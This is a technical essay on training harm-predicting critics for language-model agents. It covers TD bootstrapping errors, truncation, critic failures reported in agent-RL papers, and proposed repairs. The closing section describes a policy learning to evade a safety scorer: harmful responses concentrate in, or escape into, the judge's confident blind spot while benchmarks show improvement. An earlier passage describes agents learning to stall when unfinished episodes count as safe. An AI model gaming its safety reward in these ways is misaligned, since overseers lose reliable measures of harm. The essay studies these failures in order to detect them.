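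Small errors can do as much damage as large ones if they all have the same sign. Suppose the head always settles 0.002 below its target. Under one-step TD, each turn inherits the next turn's shortfall and adds its own, so over 50 turns the prediction at turn 1 ends up 0.1 too low. That would completely hide a true risk of 10%, and no single residual would look suspicious. The shortfall at turn 1 is about 0.007 with $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.002 with Monte Carlo targets.

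*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) measures this kind of build-up in a toy task. An agent must choose the right one of two actions in each of $H$ states, and any mistake sends it back to the start. The experiment compares one-step TD with 64-step TD, which sums rewards over 64 real steps before bootstrapping, for $H$ between 256 and 4,096. The two had similar TD errors, but the one-step estimates were much further from the true values, and their error grew with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower updates helped little or not at all. The task rewards success. Its moves are deterministic, so random transitions can't explain the result.

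### Histories never repeat

In a small game, a learning program visits the same state thousands of times, so random variation in the targets averages out. The database agent reaches turn 3 with a given history only once, so it gets a single target for that history. That target is 0.6 if the connection leads to production and 0 if it doesn't, and neither is the correct value.

Randomness can come from tool results, user replies and the model's own sampling. AgentPRM's labels avoid randomness from tool results by assuming a deterministic environment. Even if each turn could go only ten ways, five turns would give 100,000 possible histories.

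The head therefore has to average over situations that it represents as similar, which is hard when labels are scarce. A set of 3,000 episodes with 50 turns each contains 150,000 histories but only 3,000 labels. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, only three labels are 1. Any detail found only in those three episodes, such as a customer's name, then predicts harm perfectly in the training data. A linear head on a vector of 4,096 numbers has more parameters than there are episodes, so it could generally fit every final label exactly without learning anything about danger. Neither Monte Carlo targets nor bootstrapping prevents this.

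Generalising between histories also causes a problem specific to bootstrapped targets. The history before turn 20 contains the whole history before turn 19, so the model's vectors for the two are likely to be similar. An update that raises the prediction at turn 19 will then tend to raise the prediction at turn 20, which is the target for turn 19.

### The policy moves while the head learns

A cost value describes one policy, so a head that lags behind training assigns blame based on an earlier policy. The lag matters most when the agent becomes more dangerous. If pressure to finish tasks raises the database agent's chance of running the unchecked migration on production from 0.6 to 0.9, the true cost advantage of choosing the default connection rises from 0.1 to 0.15. A head that still estimates 0.1 understates it by a third.

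Training on old episodes can also make a bootstrapping head's predictions grow without limit. This can happen when training combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data, which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto call the deadly triad in their textbook. Function approximation means that states share parameters, as they do in any neural network. Off-policy data, such as old episodes, come from a different policy than the one whose values the head is estimating.

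van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, illustrate this with two states that share one parameter $w$. The first state has the predicted value $w$ and leads to the second, which has the predicted value $2w$. All rewards are zero, so the correct $w$ is zero. If the program updates only the first state, without a discount, each update changes $w$ by

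$$\alpha\,(2w - w) = \alpha w$$

so $w$ moves away from zero every time. With a step size of 0.1, a starting value of 0.01 becomes 1.2 after 50 updates and 138 after 100. Data from the current policy would prevent this, because they would include the second state often enough to pull $w$ back down.

A cost head could face a similar imbalance if its training data contained many early turns and few late ones. A sigmoid output would keep its predictions between 0 and 1, so the head would fail by predicting nearly 0 or nearly 1 for almost everything, rather than by predicting huge numbers.

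To see how often the triad causes trouble in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained game-playing networks on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. True values could not exceed 100. With the simplest update, predictions passed 100 in 61% of runs and often reached more than a million, but they never grew without limit and usually came back down. Predictions above 100 were much rarer when the program bootstrapped from a separate copy of the network that it updated only occasionally, or when it added up rewards from more real steps before bootstrapping. Larger networks were less stable. The networks predicted game scores rather than harm, and the program always learned about the action with the highest predicted value, which a cost head in PPO doesn't do.

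According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, one-step TD with a linear function and data from the current policy converges to a good approximation. A linear head without a sigmoid, on a frozen language model, meets these conditions as long as the agent's policy is fixed and the episodes come from that policy. However, *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, warns that training can diverge even on the current policy's data. Such data are also hard to guarantee. According to Li, Elmahdy and colleagues, memory limits force a program to split each batch into parts and update on them one after another, so the policy has already changed by the time the program reaches the later parts.

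A policy trained against the head favors calls whose risk the head underestimates. Suppose two calls each have a true risk of 0.2, and the head's prediction for each is independently 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low with equal probability. If the policy picks the call with the lower prediction, the average predicted risk of its picks is 0.15. With eight such calls, it is about 0.10, half the true figure. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes how TD then uses these low estimates as targets for other states. It compared a common method's predicted costs with the average cost over 100 test episodes and found that the method severely underestimated cost and often exceeded its cost limit. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies the same bias as a key cause of constraint violations. Both papers study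 costs rather than success, but neither involves language models.

### Episodes that run out of turns

Most training programs stop an episode at a turn limit. *Gymnasium* (2024), a standard interface for reinforcement learning, calls this truncation and separates it from termination, when the episode ends by itself. The final value is zero after termination because nothing more can happen, but after truncation the program must estimate what would have followed, since the agent could have gone on.

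Many programs use zero as the bootstrapped value for unfinished episodes. For task reward, this treats the unfinished task as a failure, which is pessimistic and encourages the agent to finish in time. For cost, however, it treats the unfinished episode as safe.

Suppose the database agent finds that it is on production in 100 episodes. In 42 it runs the migration, in 28 it stops and asks, and in 30 it is still running read-only checks when it reaches the limit. If those 30 would have ended in the same proportions as the other 70, the true risk is $42/70 = 0.6$.

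| Treatment of the 30 unfinished episodes | Estimated risk |
|---|---|
| Count them as safe | 0.42 |
| Count them as harmful | 0.72 |
| Leave them out | 0.60 |
| Bootstrap from the correct value at the cut-off | 0.60 |
| Bootstrap by mistake from the start of the next episode | 0.45 |

The last row describes a programming error that is easy to make. *rl-triton* (2026), which describes software for computing such estimates, warns that the value stored after a truncated step belongs to the next episode, so the program must supply the continuation value separately.

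Counting unfinished episodes as safe also rewards the policy for stalling. For example, if an agent is working in a production database with a predicted risk of 0.6, listing tables until the episode reaches its limit earns it a credit of 0.6, the same as stopping to ask the user. The agent would learn to stall, and the danger would return when a user told it to continue.

Leaving out the episodes that reach the limit works only if they resemble the finished ones, but careful agents may well take longer. Bootstrapping also depends on the finished episodes. If the head treats all 100 cases alike, its value $V$ must satisfy $V = 0.42 + 0.3V$, which gives the correct 0.6. If every episode of some kind reaches the limit, the equation for that kind becomes $V = V$. Any value satisfies this, so the head can keep its initial prediction.

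If the same limit applies in use, the cut-off is a real ending. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* that the agent's input should then include the time remaining. Without it, states that look the same get a target of zero when time is up and a bootstrapped target otherwise, and the head learns an inaccurate average of the two. On simulated robots, PPO without this input often diverged badly without discounting, the setting that suits harm estimates. A language model can count past turns in its history, but the limit isn't available to it unless the prompt states it.

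An unfinished episode can be harmful even when the time limit is real. An agent cut off after dropping the old table and before filling the new one has destroyed data, so the label should come from a check of the database at that moment. Some harm may occur after the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues describe a game in which a jump earns 1 point and every step afterwards loses 1, so the best strategy is to jump at the last moment. A coding agent could similarly start a deletion job that runs after the episode ends.

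### Bias against variance

Monte Carlo targets avoid most of these faults because they contain no predictions. In return they include all the luck between a turn and the end of the episode. The partly wrong head from the database example, which underestimates the risk on production, shows what the exchange is worth. Its one-step TD target for turn 3 is 0.05 too low on average, with a variance of 0.0125, while the Monte Carlo target is correct on average, with a variance of 0.09. Over $n$ comparable episodes, the mean squared errors are

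$$\text{TD: } 0.05^2 + \frac{0.0125}{n}, \qquad \text{Monte Carlo: } \frac{0.09}{n}$$

and the two are equal at $n = 31$. With fewer comparable episodes the biased target is closer to the truth, and with more of them Monte Carlo wins and keeps improving, while the TD error can't fall below 0.05 until the head's error on production shrinks.

Yuan and colleagues argue that a value model doesn't need variance reduction when each answer gets one score at the end, because noise doesn't build up from many separate rewards. They also argue that Monte Carlo training is stable because it is regression towards a fixed number, whereas bootstrapped targets change during training. The noise in a 0-or-1 harm label is indeed limited, since its standard deviation can't exceed 0.5. But their argument concerns mathematical answers, where right and wrong are both common. At a harm rate of one in 1,000, the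 label's standard deviation is only 0.032, but that is 32 times the risk that the head is supposed to learn.

### Checks that separate the faults

When harm is rare, a low training loss is weak evidence that the head is accurate. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, a head that always predicts zero has a mean squared error of only 0.001. The share of the label's variance that the head explains can instead make a good head look bad. Before turn 3 of the database example, a perfect head predicts 0.1 in every episode and explains none of the variance, while before turn 4 it explains 56%.

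A better check compares predicted with observed harm, turn by turn, on new episodes from the current policy. With 10,000 episodes and a harm rate of 1%, the standard error is 0.1 percentage points, which is small enough to show that a head predicting an average of 0.5% at turn 1 is wrong. If the harm rate were one in 1,000, the 100 test episodes that were enough for common harms would contain no harm 90% of the time. If a developer can copy the environment, 100 replays from a saved risky state, such as one with a production connection, can estimate a risk of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.05.

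If harmful episodes tend to stop early, histories with many turns left come mostly from harmless episodes. Measuring error by distance from the end will then make even a perfect head seem to overestimate the risk of those histories. Comparing the head with a second one trained on Monte Carlo targets, using the same histories, avoids this problem because the selection affects both equally.

The developer measures drift by saving a few hundred histories and recording the head's predictions for them after every update. Some drift is correct, because the policy is changing. Freezing the policy and continuing to train the head on fresh episodes shows how much of the drift comes from the head alone.

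| Fault | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| The label hasn't reached early turns | Late predictions match observed harm, while early ones stay near their starting value |
| Errors copied backwards | The gap between the TD head and the Monte Carlo head grows with distance from the end |
| Memorised episodes | Predictions fit the training episodes and fail on new tasks |
| Outdated values | Predictions match the harm rate of older batches but not of the latest one |
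| Unstable bootstrapping | Predictions for saved histories keep moving, or crowd towards 0 or 1, with the policy frozen |
| Truncation counted as safe | When the developer lets some cut-off episodes continue, they cause more harm than the head predicted |

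## Measured critic failures in long text episodes, and repairs

Researchers have encountered several of these faults while training language-model agents. Their critics all predicted task success, so the results apply only by analogy to critics that predict harm.

### A critic that starts with random predictions

Beechey, Yuen and colleagues (2026), in *Darwin Mobile Agent*, trained an agent to operate Android phones. They started from UI-TARS-7B, a model built for operating screens, and used eight tasks from the smartphone benchmark SPA-Bench, with at most 32 steps per episode. A language-model judge, which matched human labels about 90% of the time, decided whether each episode succeeded. The critic predicted this outcome, and PPO computed an advantage for each token.

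When the critic started with random weights and the policy trained from the first update, the policy collapsed immediately. Success lies between 0 and 1, but a random critic can predict values far outside that range. Suppose it predicts 3 at every token. Without a discount, every TD residual is zero except the last, which is $1 - 3 = -2$ after a success and $0 - 3 = -3$ after a failure. The update then makes everything the agent did less likely, even in successful episodes.

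A warm-up that trained only the critic for the first 30 updates, leaving the policy unchanged, prevented the collapse. Starting the critic at a constant prediction of 0.1 worked about as well, because the last residual is then 0.9 after a success and $-0.1$ after a failure. This starting value also let the policy learn sooner, but Beechey and colleagues still recommend a warm-up in case the value is wrong.

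Beechey and colleagues also compared two ways of handling episodes cut short by an outside fault, such as a system crash. Setting the future value to zero gave faster learning and a higher final success rate than bootstrapping from the critic's prediction at the cut-off, the method preferred in theory. They suggest that a predictable, pessimistic bias may be safer than an unreliable estimate. Both comparisons rest on training curves from only eight tasks.

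To avoid bootstrapping in the middle of a task, the program updates only on finished episodes and saves unfinished ones for a later update, by which time the policy has changed. Going from 8 phones to 32 increased the share of outdated data but did not make learning less effective. So in this experiment, the critic's wrong predictions harmed learning more than old episodes did.

### A search agent that lost its output format

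Li, Elmahdy and colleagues reported a run in which old data seem to have mattered more. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with token-level PPO to answer questions using a search tool, and the critic predicted task success. Between updates 250 and 300, the advantages became highly variable and the share of valid tool calls collapsed. The policy gradient then exploded, and the success rate fell with it.

The paper attributes the collapse to both critic errors and outdated data. The critic is probably not the only cause, because at updates 243 and 247, before the collapse, PPO's ratio between the new and old policies already varied widely on tokens that only format the output. After update 250, the model increasingly broke the required format.

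PPO's clipping offers little protection here. The objective takes the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so a token with a negative advantage and a ratio of 5 still enters the update with a weight of 5. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues therefore gave all $L$ tokens of turn $k$ one shared ratio, the geometric mean of their own ratios:

$$w_k = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L} \rho_{k,i}\Big)^{1/L}$$

If one token in a 100-token turn has a ratio of 5 and the rest have 1, the shared ratio is $5^{0.01} \approx 1.016$. The critic and its token-level advantages stay the same. Sharing the ratio cut the gradient norm by several orders of magnitude, but success still dropped sharply whenever the norm spiked to between 1,000 and 2,000.

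They then added a correction for batches that no longer match the current policy. The program computes $C$, the part of the gradient that clipping removes, and shrinks the whole update when $C$ is large:

$$g \leftarrow \frac{g}{\max(\|C\|,\,1)}$$

With both changes, the agent kept its performance on two question-answering datasets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, while the performance of ordinary PPO peaked and then collapsed. These results are averages over three runs.

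The gradient correction also stabilised GRPO, which has no critic. On five medical benchmarks, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 55.3% with the corrected GRPO and 53.9% with the repaired PPO. Search-R1, an earlier method for training search agents, reached 46.1% at its best checkpoint. Outdated data can therefore cause this kind of collapse without any critic error, so it makes sense to check the probability ratios before rebuilding the critic.

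### Values that change between turns

In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026) split the variance of a success critic's predictions within each episode into variance between turns and variance among tokens of the same turn. They used 2,048 episodes with 16,323 turns, about eight per episode, from eight checkpoints of one search-agent run. The variance between turns was larger in 93.8% of episodes, and it made up 89.5% of the total in the median episode.

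The correct cost values in the database example also change mostly between turns, because most new information comes from tool results. But the measurement describes the critic's predictions, not their accuracy. A critic whose predictions jumped wrongly at every tool result would produce the same percentages.

Their method, MPO, works at both scales:

1. The program takes the change in the critic's prediction from the start of one turn to the start of the next. At the last turn, it uses the actual outcome. Predictions inside the turn cancel.
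2. It applies GAE to these changes with $\lambda = 0.8$ per turn, which gives each turn one advantage, $A_t$.
3. It runs a separate GAE over the tokens inside each turn with $\lambda = 0.95$ per token, which gives a local advantage $a_{t,i}$ for each token.
4. It adds each token's deviation from the turn's average local advantage $\bar a_t$:

$$A_{t,i} = A_t + \beta\,(a_{t,i} - \bar a_t)$$

Suppose turn 4 of the harmful database episode had only three tokens, and the first committed the agent to the migration. The cost value rises from 0.6 to 1 at that token and stays there. The turn's cost advantage is 0.4, and the local advantages are 0.4, 0 and 0. With $\beta = 1$, the tokens get about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.27, which still average 0.4 but put the most blame on the deciding token.

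MPO's policy update uses the probability ratio of the complete turn, which is the product of the token ratios. If each of 100 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is 2.7, while the geometric mean is only 1.01. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, MPO's clipping stops any further increase for that turn. Both papers call their ratio turn-level importance sampling, but MPO allows much smaller changes per turn.

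Ren and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on search tasks and tested it on BrowseComp-Plus (difficult web research), GAIA (general assistant tasks) and HLE (expert-level exam questions). The figures are single-attempt success rates.

| Method, 4B model | BrowseComp-Plus (%) | GAIA (%) | HLE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.34 | 33.92 | 8.51 |
| Token-level PPO | 40.85 | 31.71 | 7.22 |
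| MPO without within-turn credit ($\beta = 0$) | 41.80 | 34.20 | 7.88 |
| MPO with token-level ratios | 45.72 | 36.35 | 8.89 |
| Full MPO | 48.08 | 39.47 | 9.92 |

Turn-level credit added only 0.7 to 2.5 points over PPO, and within-turn credit added another 2.0 to 6.3, even though the critic's values change mostly between turns. The decisive tokens inside a turn appear to matter more than their share of the variance suggests.

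The ablation used one run per setting, and the sweep of $\lambda$ suggests that single runs are noisy. Raising $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.85 reduced the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.72 points, while lowering $\lambda$ from 0.80 to 0.60 reduced it by only 0.57. Ren and colleagues also evaluated the best checkpoint of each run, so these figures would not show a late collapse.

On Automation Bench, which checks the final state after an automation task, having a critic mattered more than refining it. GRPO, which has no critic, scored 4.33%, ordinary PPO 11.67% and MPO 13.33%. In these experiments, PPO and MPO both trained the critic directly on the final outcome and used bootstrapping only to compute advantages for the policy.

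### Doing without a critic

*VinePPO* (2024) replaced the value network with replays like those used to make soft step labels. It estimates the value of each intermediate point as the average outcome of replays from that point, and uses the change in value from one point to the next as PPO's advantage. It doesn't train the policy directly on the replays.

Jiang and colleagues, who found PPO steady but slow to warm up, avoid both the critic and the replays. Their method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), scores turns by comparing them with turns from successful episodes:

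1. A small embedding model turns each history and action into a vector, so that turns with similar meanings lie close together.
2. The program forms two clouds of vectors, one from all sampled turns and one from turns in successful episodes.
3. It computes the Wasserstein distance, the least movement that would turn one cloud into the other. The calculation also yields a score $v$ for every turn, from the problem

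$$\max_{v}\ \mathbb{E}_{\text{successful}}[v] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{all}}[v] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |v(z) - v(z')| \le d(z, z')$$

where $z$ and $z'$ are the vectors of any two turns and $d$ is the distance between them. The constraint forces similar turns to have similar scores.

4. It normalises the scores into a step advantage $A_S$ and mixes them with GRPO's episode advantage $A_E$, using a weight $\omega$:

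$$\hat A = \frac{A_E + \omega A_S}{1 + \omega}$$

The online version takes its successes from the current batch. The offline version uses successes stored from the initial policy, so it can learn even from a batch that has none.

Jiang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on seven question-answering benchmarks with three random seeds. The online version of HPO averaged 44.1% and the offline version 43.9%, against 40.5% for PPO and 39.5% for GRPO. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.3 points for offline HPO, 1.5 for PPO and 3.6 for GRPO. On the crafting game TextCraft, both versions of HPO succeeded 93% of the time, PPO 89% and GRPO 87%. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on step scores alone, without the episode advantage. Its reward rose steadily, and the final model was only slightly worse than with the full method.

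PPO was slightly more accurate than GRPO here and varied less between seeds, so the results show a better alternative to the critic but not that the critic failed. The proof that HPO's scores have bounded variance also matters less than it seems, because the program rescales the scores to a standard deviation of 1 before using them.

### A critic that predicts success directly

Other researchers kept the critic and changed what it has to learn. In *Turn-PPO*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that a token-level critic has to fit two very different kinds of step, because the text grows by one token within a response but by a whole tool result between responses. As a result, they argue, the critic learns an average of the two. Turn-PPO evaluates the critic only at the last token before each response, treats the entire response as one action, and applies GAE and clipping per turn. It takes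 as much compute as token-level PPO.

They trained three Qwen models, with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, on WebShop and on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle with irreversible moves. GRPO often collapsed abruptly on both tasks, especially when the model wrote long reasoning. They report that PPO was steadier and that a turn-level version of PPO did better still. MPO without within-turn credit is nearly the same design as turn-level PPO, so its small lead over PPO gives a rough idea of how much working at the turn level contributes on its own.

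Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether a PPO critic can tell good actions from bad ones, as policy updates require. The critic predicted returns from successful tasks in WebShop and in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The researchers sampled several actions from the same history, replayed each one several times, and checked whether the critic ranked pairs of actions in the same order as the replays. The critic's accuracy fell with distance from the end of the episode, and was close to the 50% expected from random guessing for the most distant third of histories. During training, its loss first fell, then rose again and fluctuated.

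Part of that decline may come from the test itself. Early actions often differ too little in value for replays to rank them reliably. If two actions succeed 50% and 55% of the time, eight replays of each put them in the right order in only about 58% of cases, so even a perfect critic would seem close to random.

The proposed repair, SCALE, adds a second critic head that predicts the probability of success. Of the methods tested, it is the most similar to a cost value head.

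1. The success head learns with cross-entropy from the episode's outcome, which serves as the target at every turn. These are Monte Carlo targets.
2. The program takes the change in predicted success at each turn and replaces the final prediction with the real outcome.
3. It sums these changes over later turns with a GAE-style decay, which gives the success advantage $\hat A^S_t$.
4. It measures how reliable the success head is on the current batch:

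$$c = \text{clip}\Big(1 - \frac{\text{BS}}{\bar S(1 - \bar S)},\, 0,\, 1\Big) \times \text{clip}(\text{EV},\, 0,\, 1)$$

BS is the Brier score, the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities, and $\bar S$ is the batch's success rate. A head that always predicted $\bar S$ would make the first factor zero. EV is the explained variance, the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions account for.

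5. It adds the success advantage to the ordinary one, with a fixed weight $\beta$, and gives the result to every token of the turn:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A^V_t + \beta\, c\, \hat A^S_t$$

With a 7-billion-parameter model, SCALE succeeded on 97.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 83.8% of WebShop tasks, averaged over three runs. PPO reached 80.4% and 68.7%, and the best competing method reached 94.5% and 79.7%. The ablation used Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks, BFCL-v4 and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate apps, and its results are averaged over four attempts per task.

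| Version | BFCL-v4 (%) | AppWorld (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCALE | 51.75 | 49.12 |
| No reliability weight | 48.00 | 45.83 |
| No success credit in the advantage | 46.25 | 43.97 |
| No success head | 43.25 | 39.91 |
| Success credit from one-step TD | 39.75 | 31.14 |
| No return head | 29.75 | 20.18 |
| Ordinary PPO | 36.25 | 26.68 |

Agents trained with one-step TD success credit did worse than agents trained with no success credit. With one-step credit, each turn's score depends entirely on two neighbouring predictions, while the multi-turn sum includes the real outcome. This comparison is the most direct evidence in these experiments that relying too heavily on a critic's predictions harms an agent's training.

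The ablation also leaves part of the gain unexplained. Without the success head, SCALE should be close to PPO, yet it scored 7 points higher than PPO on one benchmark and 13 on the other. This may be because SCALE gives all tokens in a turn the same advantage.

### Dense credit from too few samples

Another line of work gets step credit by comparing rollouts. GiGPO, a variant of GRPO, finds states shared by several runs of the same task and compares how those runs continued. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* that such comparisons often rest on one sample.

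In their example, eight runs reach the same state. Seven take action A, of which six succeed, and one takes action B and succeeds. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation 0.33, so GiGPO gives B a credit of $0.125/0.33 \approx 0.38$, while A's seven runs average about $-0.05$. The policy therefore learns to prefer B, which succeeded in its only run, over A, which succeeded in six of seven. During training, the share of such lopsided states rose from 9% to 28%.

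Their method, ECPO, has no critic. It groups the runs by action, ignoring differences in wording, and moves each action's average return $\bar G_u$ towards the state's average $\mu$. The fewer samples $n_u$ the action has, the further it moves:

$$\tilde\mu_u = \frac{n_u \bar G_u + \kappa\mu}{n_u + \kappa}$$

The program normalises these estimates into advantages and multiplies them by a gate:

$$g = \tanh\!\Big(\frac{n}{\tau}\Big) \cdot \frac{B}{B + W}$$

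Here $n$ is the number of runs through the state, $B$ is the variance between actions, and $W$ is the variance among runs that took the same action. The constants $\kappa$ and $\tau$ control how many samples the program needs before it relies on an estimate. If runs with the same action end very differently, the gate closes and the update uses GRPO's ordinary advantage.

In the example, the gate accounts for almost all of the reduction in B's credit. With $\kappa = 2$, B's estimate falls from 1 to 0.92, but dividing by the small spread between the two actions then raises its credit to 1.34, more than three times GiGPO's. The variance is only 0.002 between actions and 0.107 within them, so the gate is at most 0.02 and B's final credit is at most 0.03.

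With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, ECPO beat GiGPO by 5.2 points on ALFWorld and 7.3 on WebShop. With 7 billion parameters, it raised success from 90.8% to 91.9% on ALFWorld and from 72.4% to 74.7% on WebShop. Its advantage on ALFWorld was 4.7, 5.2 and 3.9 points with groups of 4, 8 and 10 runs, so it didn't depend on one group size.

Liu, Kai and colleagues report the same 90.8% for GiGPO on ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, so the papers can be roughly compared. Ordinary PPO reached 80.4%, ECPO 91.9% and SCALE 97.4%. A plain critic did worse than comparing rollouts, and a critic with a success head did better than both.

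### Repairs for a cost value head

The turn- and token-level changes apply to harm with almost no modification. A cost value head can supply MPO's turn and token advantages, and the shared probability ratio doesn't depend on what the critic predicts. The multi-turn sum in SCALE also suits harm, because it includes the real label in each turn's score. Li, Elmahdy and colleagues' gradient correction needs more care, because a rare harmful episode probably has the largest advantages in its batch. If clipping removes part of that episode's gradient, the correction could shrink the only update from which the model could learn about harm.

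Starting the critic at a constant also works, but the constant must match the rate of harmful episodes. A sigmoid head with all weights at zero predicts 0.5 for every turn. If one episode in 1,000 is harmful, the final turn of each harmless episode would then earn a credit of 0.5 for removing a risk that the critic had wrongly predicted. Setting the bias to $\ln(0.001/0.999) \approx -6.9$ and leaving the other weights at zero makes the initial prediction 0.001.

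A short warm-up can't replace this step. Thirty updates of 256 steps each, the size Beechey and colleagues used, amount to about 240 full-length episodes. At the same harm rate, there is a 79% chance that none of these episodes is harmful, in which case the head would learn only to predict zero.

Setting the future value to zero after a crash is the wrong rule for harm, because it counts the crashed episode as safe. Setting it to 1 would be pessimistic, but this fails because harm is rare. If 5% of episodes crash and 0.1% are actually harmful, there would be 50 false harms for every real one. It is better to leave crashed episodes out of the update, as long as the agent's own commands didn't cause the crash.

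VinePPO-style replays are even noisier than replay labels because each advantage is the difference between two estimates. With 16 replays before the database agent chooses the default connection and 16 after, the standard error of the difference is 12.5 percentage points, which is larger than the 10-point rise the replays are meant to detect.

HPO's smoothness constraint forces commands with almost identical vectors to have almost identical scores, so a command that names the staging database may score almost the same as one that names production. HPO's offline version would also need a store of harmful episodes. Collecting 100 from an agent that does harm once in 1,000 episodes would take about 100,000 episodes, unless the developer generated harmful episodes artificially, as in StepGuard's training.

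ECPO's gate fails in a less obvious way when harm is rare. Suppose eight runs reach the same state, where seven read the README and one reads the changelog. The changelog run causes harm much later, for an unrelated reason. The seven README runs all end without harm, so there is no variance among runs with the same action, and $B/(B+W)$ is 1 instead of 0.02. Reading the changelog gets the full blame of 1.34. The gate worked for success because the common action sometimes failed, which showed how much luck was involved. With rare harm, the common action nearly always has the same outcome, so one unlucky run looks like clear evidence against its action.

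SCALE's reliability weight has the same problem. In the database example, even a perfect cost head explains only 31% of the variance over all five turns. Both factors of the weight are then 0.31, and their product is 0.10. No training could raise the weight, because the outcome is hard to predict early on. When harm is rare, most batches contain none, so their labels don't vary. The weight for such a batch drops to zero for practically any head that ever predicts danger, and near misses in that batch have no effect on the update.

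Measuring reliability over the last 10,000 episodes would avoid the zeros, since at one harmful episode in 1,000, that window would include about ten. With 256 episodes per batch, the weight would then partly reflect how well the head performed up to 39 batches ago, on episodes from a policy that has since changed.

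## When the policy learns the scorer's blind spots

A step scorer can be accurate on past episodes and still fail as a reward, because those episodes come from an agent that hadn't been trained on its scores. Suppose last month's episodes contained 100 unsafe tool calls and the scorer caught 90 of them. Training on its scores makes calls like those 90 rarer. The step reward doesn't discourage calls like the other ten, and the task reward encourages them if they help finish the job. Once the agent has stopped making the calls the scorer recognises, the scorer catches none of the unsafe calls that remain, though it would still catch 90% of last month's. This can happen without the agent knowing that the scorer exists, because each update makes rewarded behaviour more likely.

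### The share and the amount of missed harm

The ten missed calls may become rarer or more common as training goes on. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) measures which happens. Jev is a commercial safety judge that answers a fixed yes-or-no question about a response with only a probability $p$. Its confidence is $c = \max(p, 1-p)$. When $c$ falls below a threshold, here 0.93, a developer can send the response to a stronger judge. A confident miss is a harmful response that Jev passes as safe with confidence above the threshold, so it never reaches the stronger judge.

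A separate reference judge decides which responses are harmful. If $N$ is the number of responses to harmful prompts, $H$ the number of those that the reference judge calls harmful and $M$ the number of confident misses, the gate-pass rate (GPR) and the passed-harm rate (PHR) are

$$\text{GPR} = \frac{M}{H}, \qquad \text{PHR} = \frac{M}{N} = \text{GPR} \times \frac{H}{N}$$

In concentration, the GPR rises while the PHR falls, so there is less harm, but a larger share of it lies in the scorer's blind spot. In escape, the PHR rises instead.

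| Made-up example | Before training | Concentration | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses to harmful prompts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Harmful, according to the reference judge | 100 | 20 | 60 |
| Of these, flagged or uncertain | 90 | 15 | 30 |
| Of these, confidently passed | 10 | 5 | 30 |
| Gate-pass rate | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Passed-harm rate | 1% | 0.5% | 3% |

In both cases, the harm that the scorer can detect falls by at least two thirds and the gate-pass rate rises. A developer who looks only at the scorer's output therefore sees progress in both, and needs the passed-harm rate to tell them apart.

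### Concentration and escape in training

Lee and colleagues trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with GRPO. Each episode was a single response without tools. The reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm on harmful prompts, and one minus its probability of refusal on other prompts. Qwen3Guard, the main reference judge, labelled all 76,800 responses in each run but did not contribute to the reward. The table compares the first 50 updates with updates 150 to 299, for two Llama runs per reward.

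| Reward on harmful prompts | Harmful responses (%) | Gate-pass rate (%) | Passed-harm rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | 10.3 → 3.0 and 13.9 → 4.0 | 14.3 → 18.1 and 12.5 → 32.1 | 1.48 → 0.54 and 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Jev's verdict as 0 or 1 | 17.1 → 16.5 and 19.5 → 12.4 | 14.1 → 23.9 and 10.3 → 30.2 | 2.41 → 3.93 and 2.00 → 3.74 |
| WildGuard's probability | 8.8 → 0.4 and 10.1 → 0.6 | 3.1 → 55.2 and 1.5 → 33.0 | 0.27 → 0.21 and 0.16 → 0.21 |

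Training with Jev's probability as a reward led to concentration. The passed-harm rate fell in all eleven runs on the two models, some of which included an extra reward for helpfulness. In seven runs, the 95% interval for the change excluded zero. The gate-pass rate rose in nine runs.

Rounding the same probability to 0 or 1 led to escape. The passed-harm rate rose significantly in both runs, yet the success rate of attacks on HarmBench fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the reward. One likely cause is that a rounded reward often can't rank responses. In 92% of the groups of eight responses to a harmful prompt, all eight got the same reward, so GRPO learned nothing from them. With the unrounded probability, this happened in 70% to 75% of groups. This matters for guard models because most of them choose from two or three labels.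 The evidence is narrow because Lee and colleagues tried the rounded reward only on Llama, and the rise was significant only on medical and mental-health prompts, where a second reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, found no significant change.

That second judge mattered more when the reward came from WildGuard, an open guard model. The passed-harm rate stayed flat when judged by Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs when judged by gpt-oss-120b, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one and from 1.18% to 1.54% in the other. The first rise was significant. Of 310 late responses of the kind that caused the rise, Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 unsafe.

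Reference judges can also overstate how often a scorer confidently passes harmful responses. Two people labelled 200 late responses from two of the Llama runs. The final human label was "harmful" for only 13.3% of the responses that Jev confidently passed and Qwen3Guard flagged. Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference judges overstate the level of these confident misses seven- to ninefold. The two labellers often disagreed, though, and none of the confident misses got a harmful label from both.

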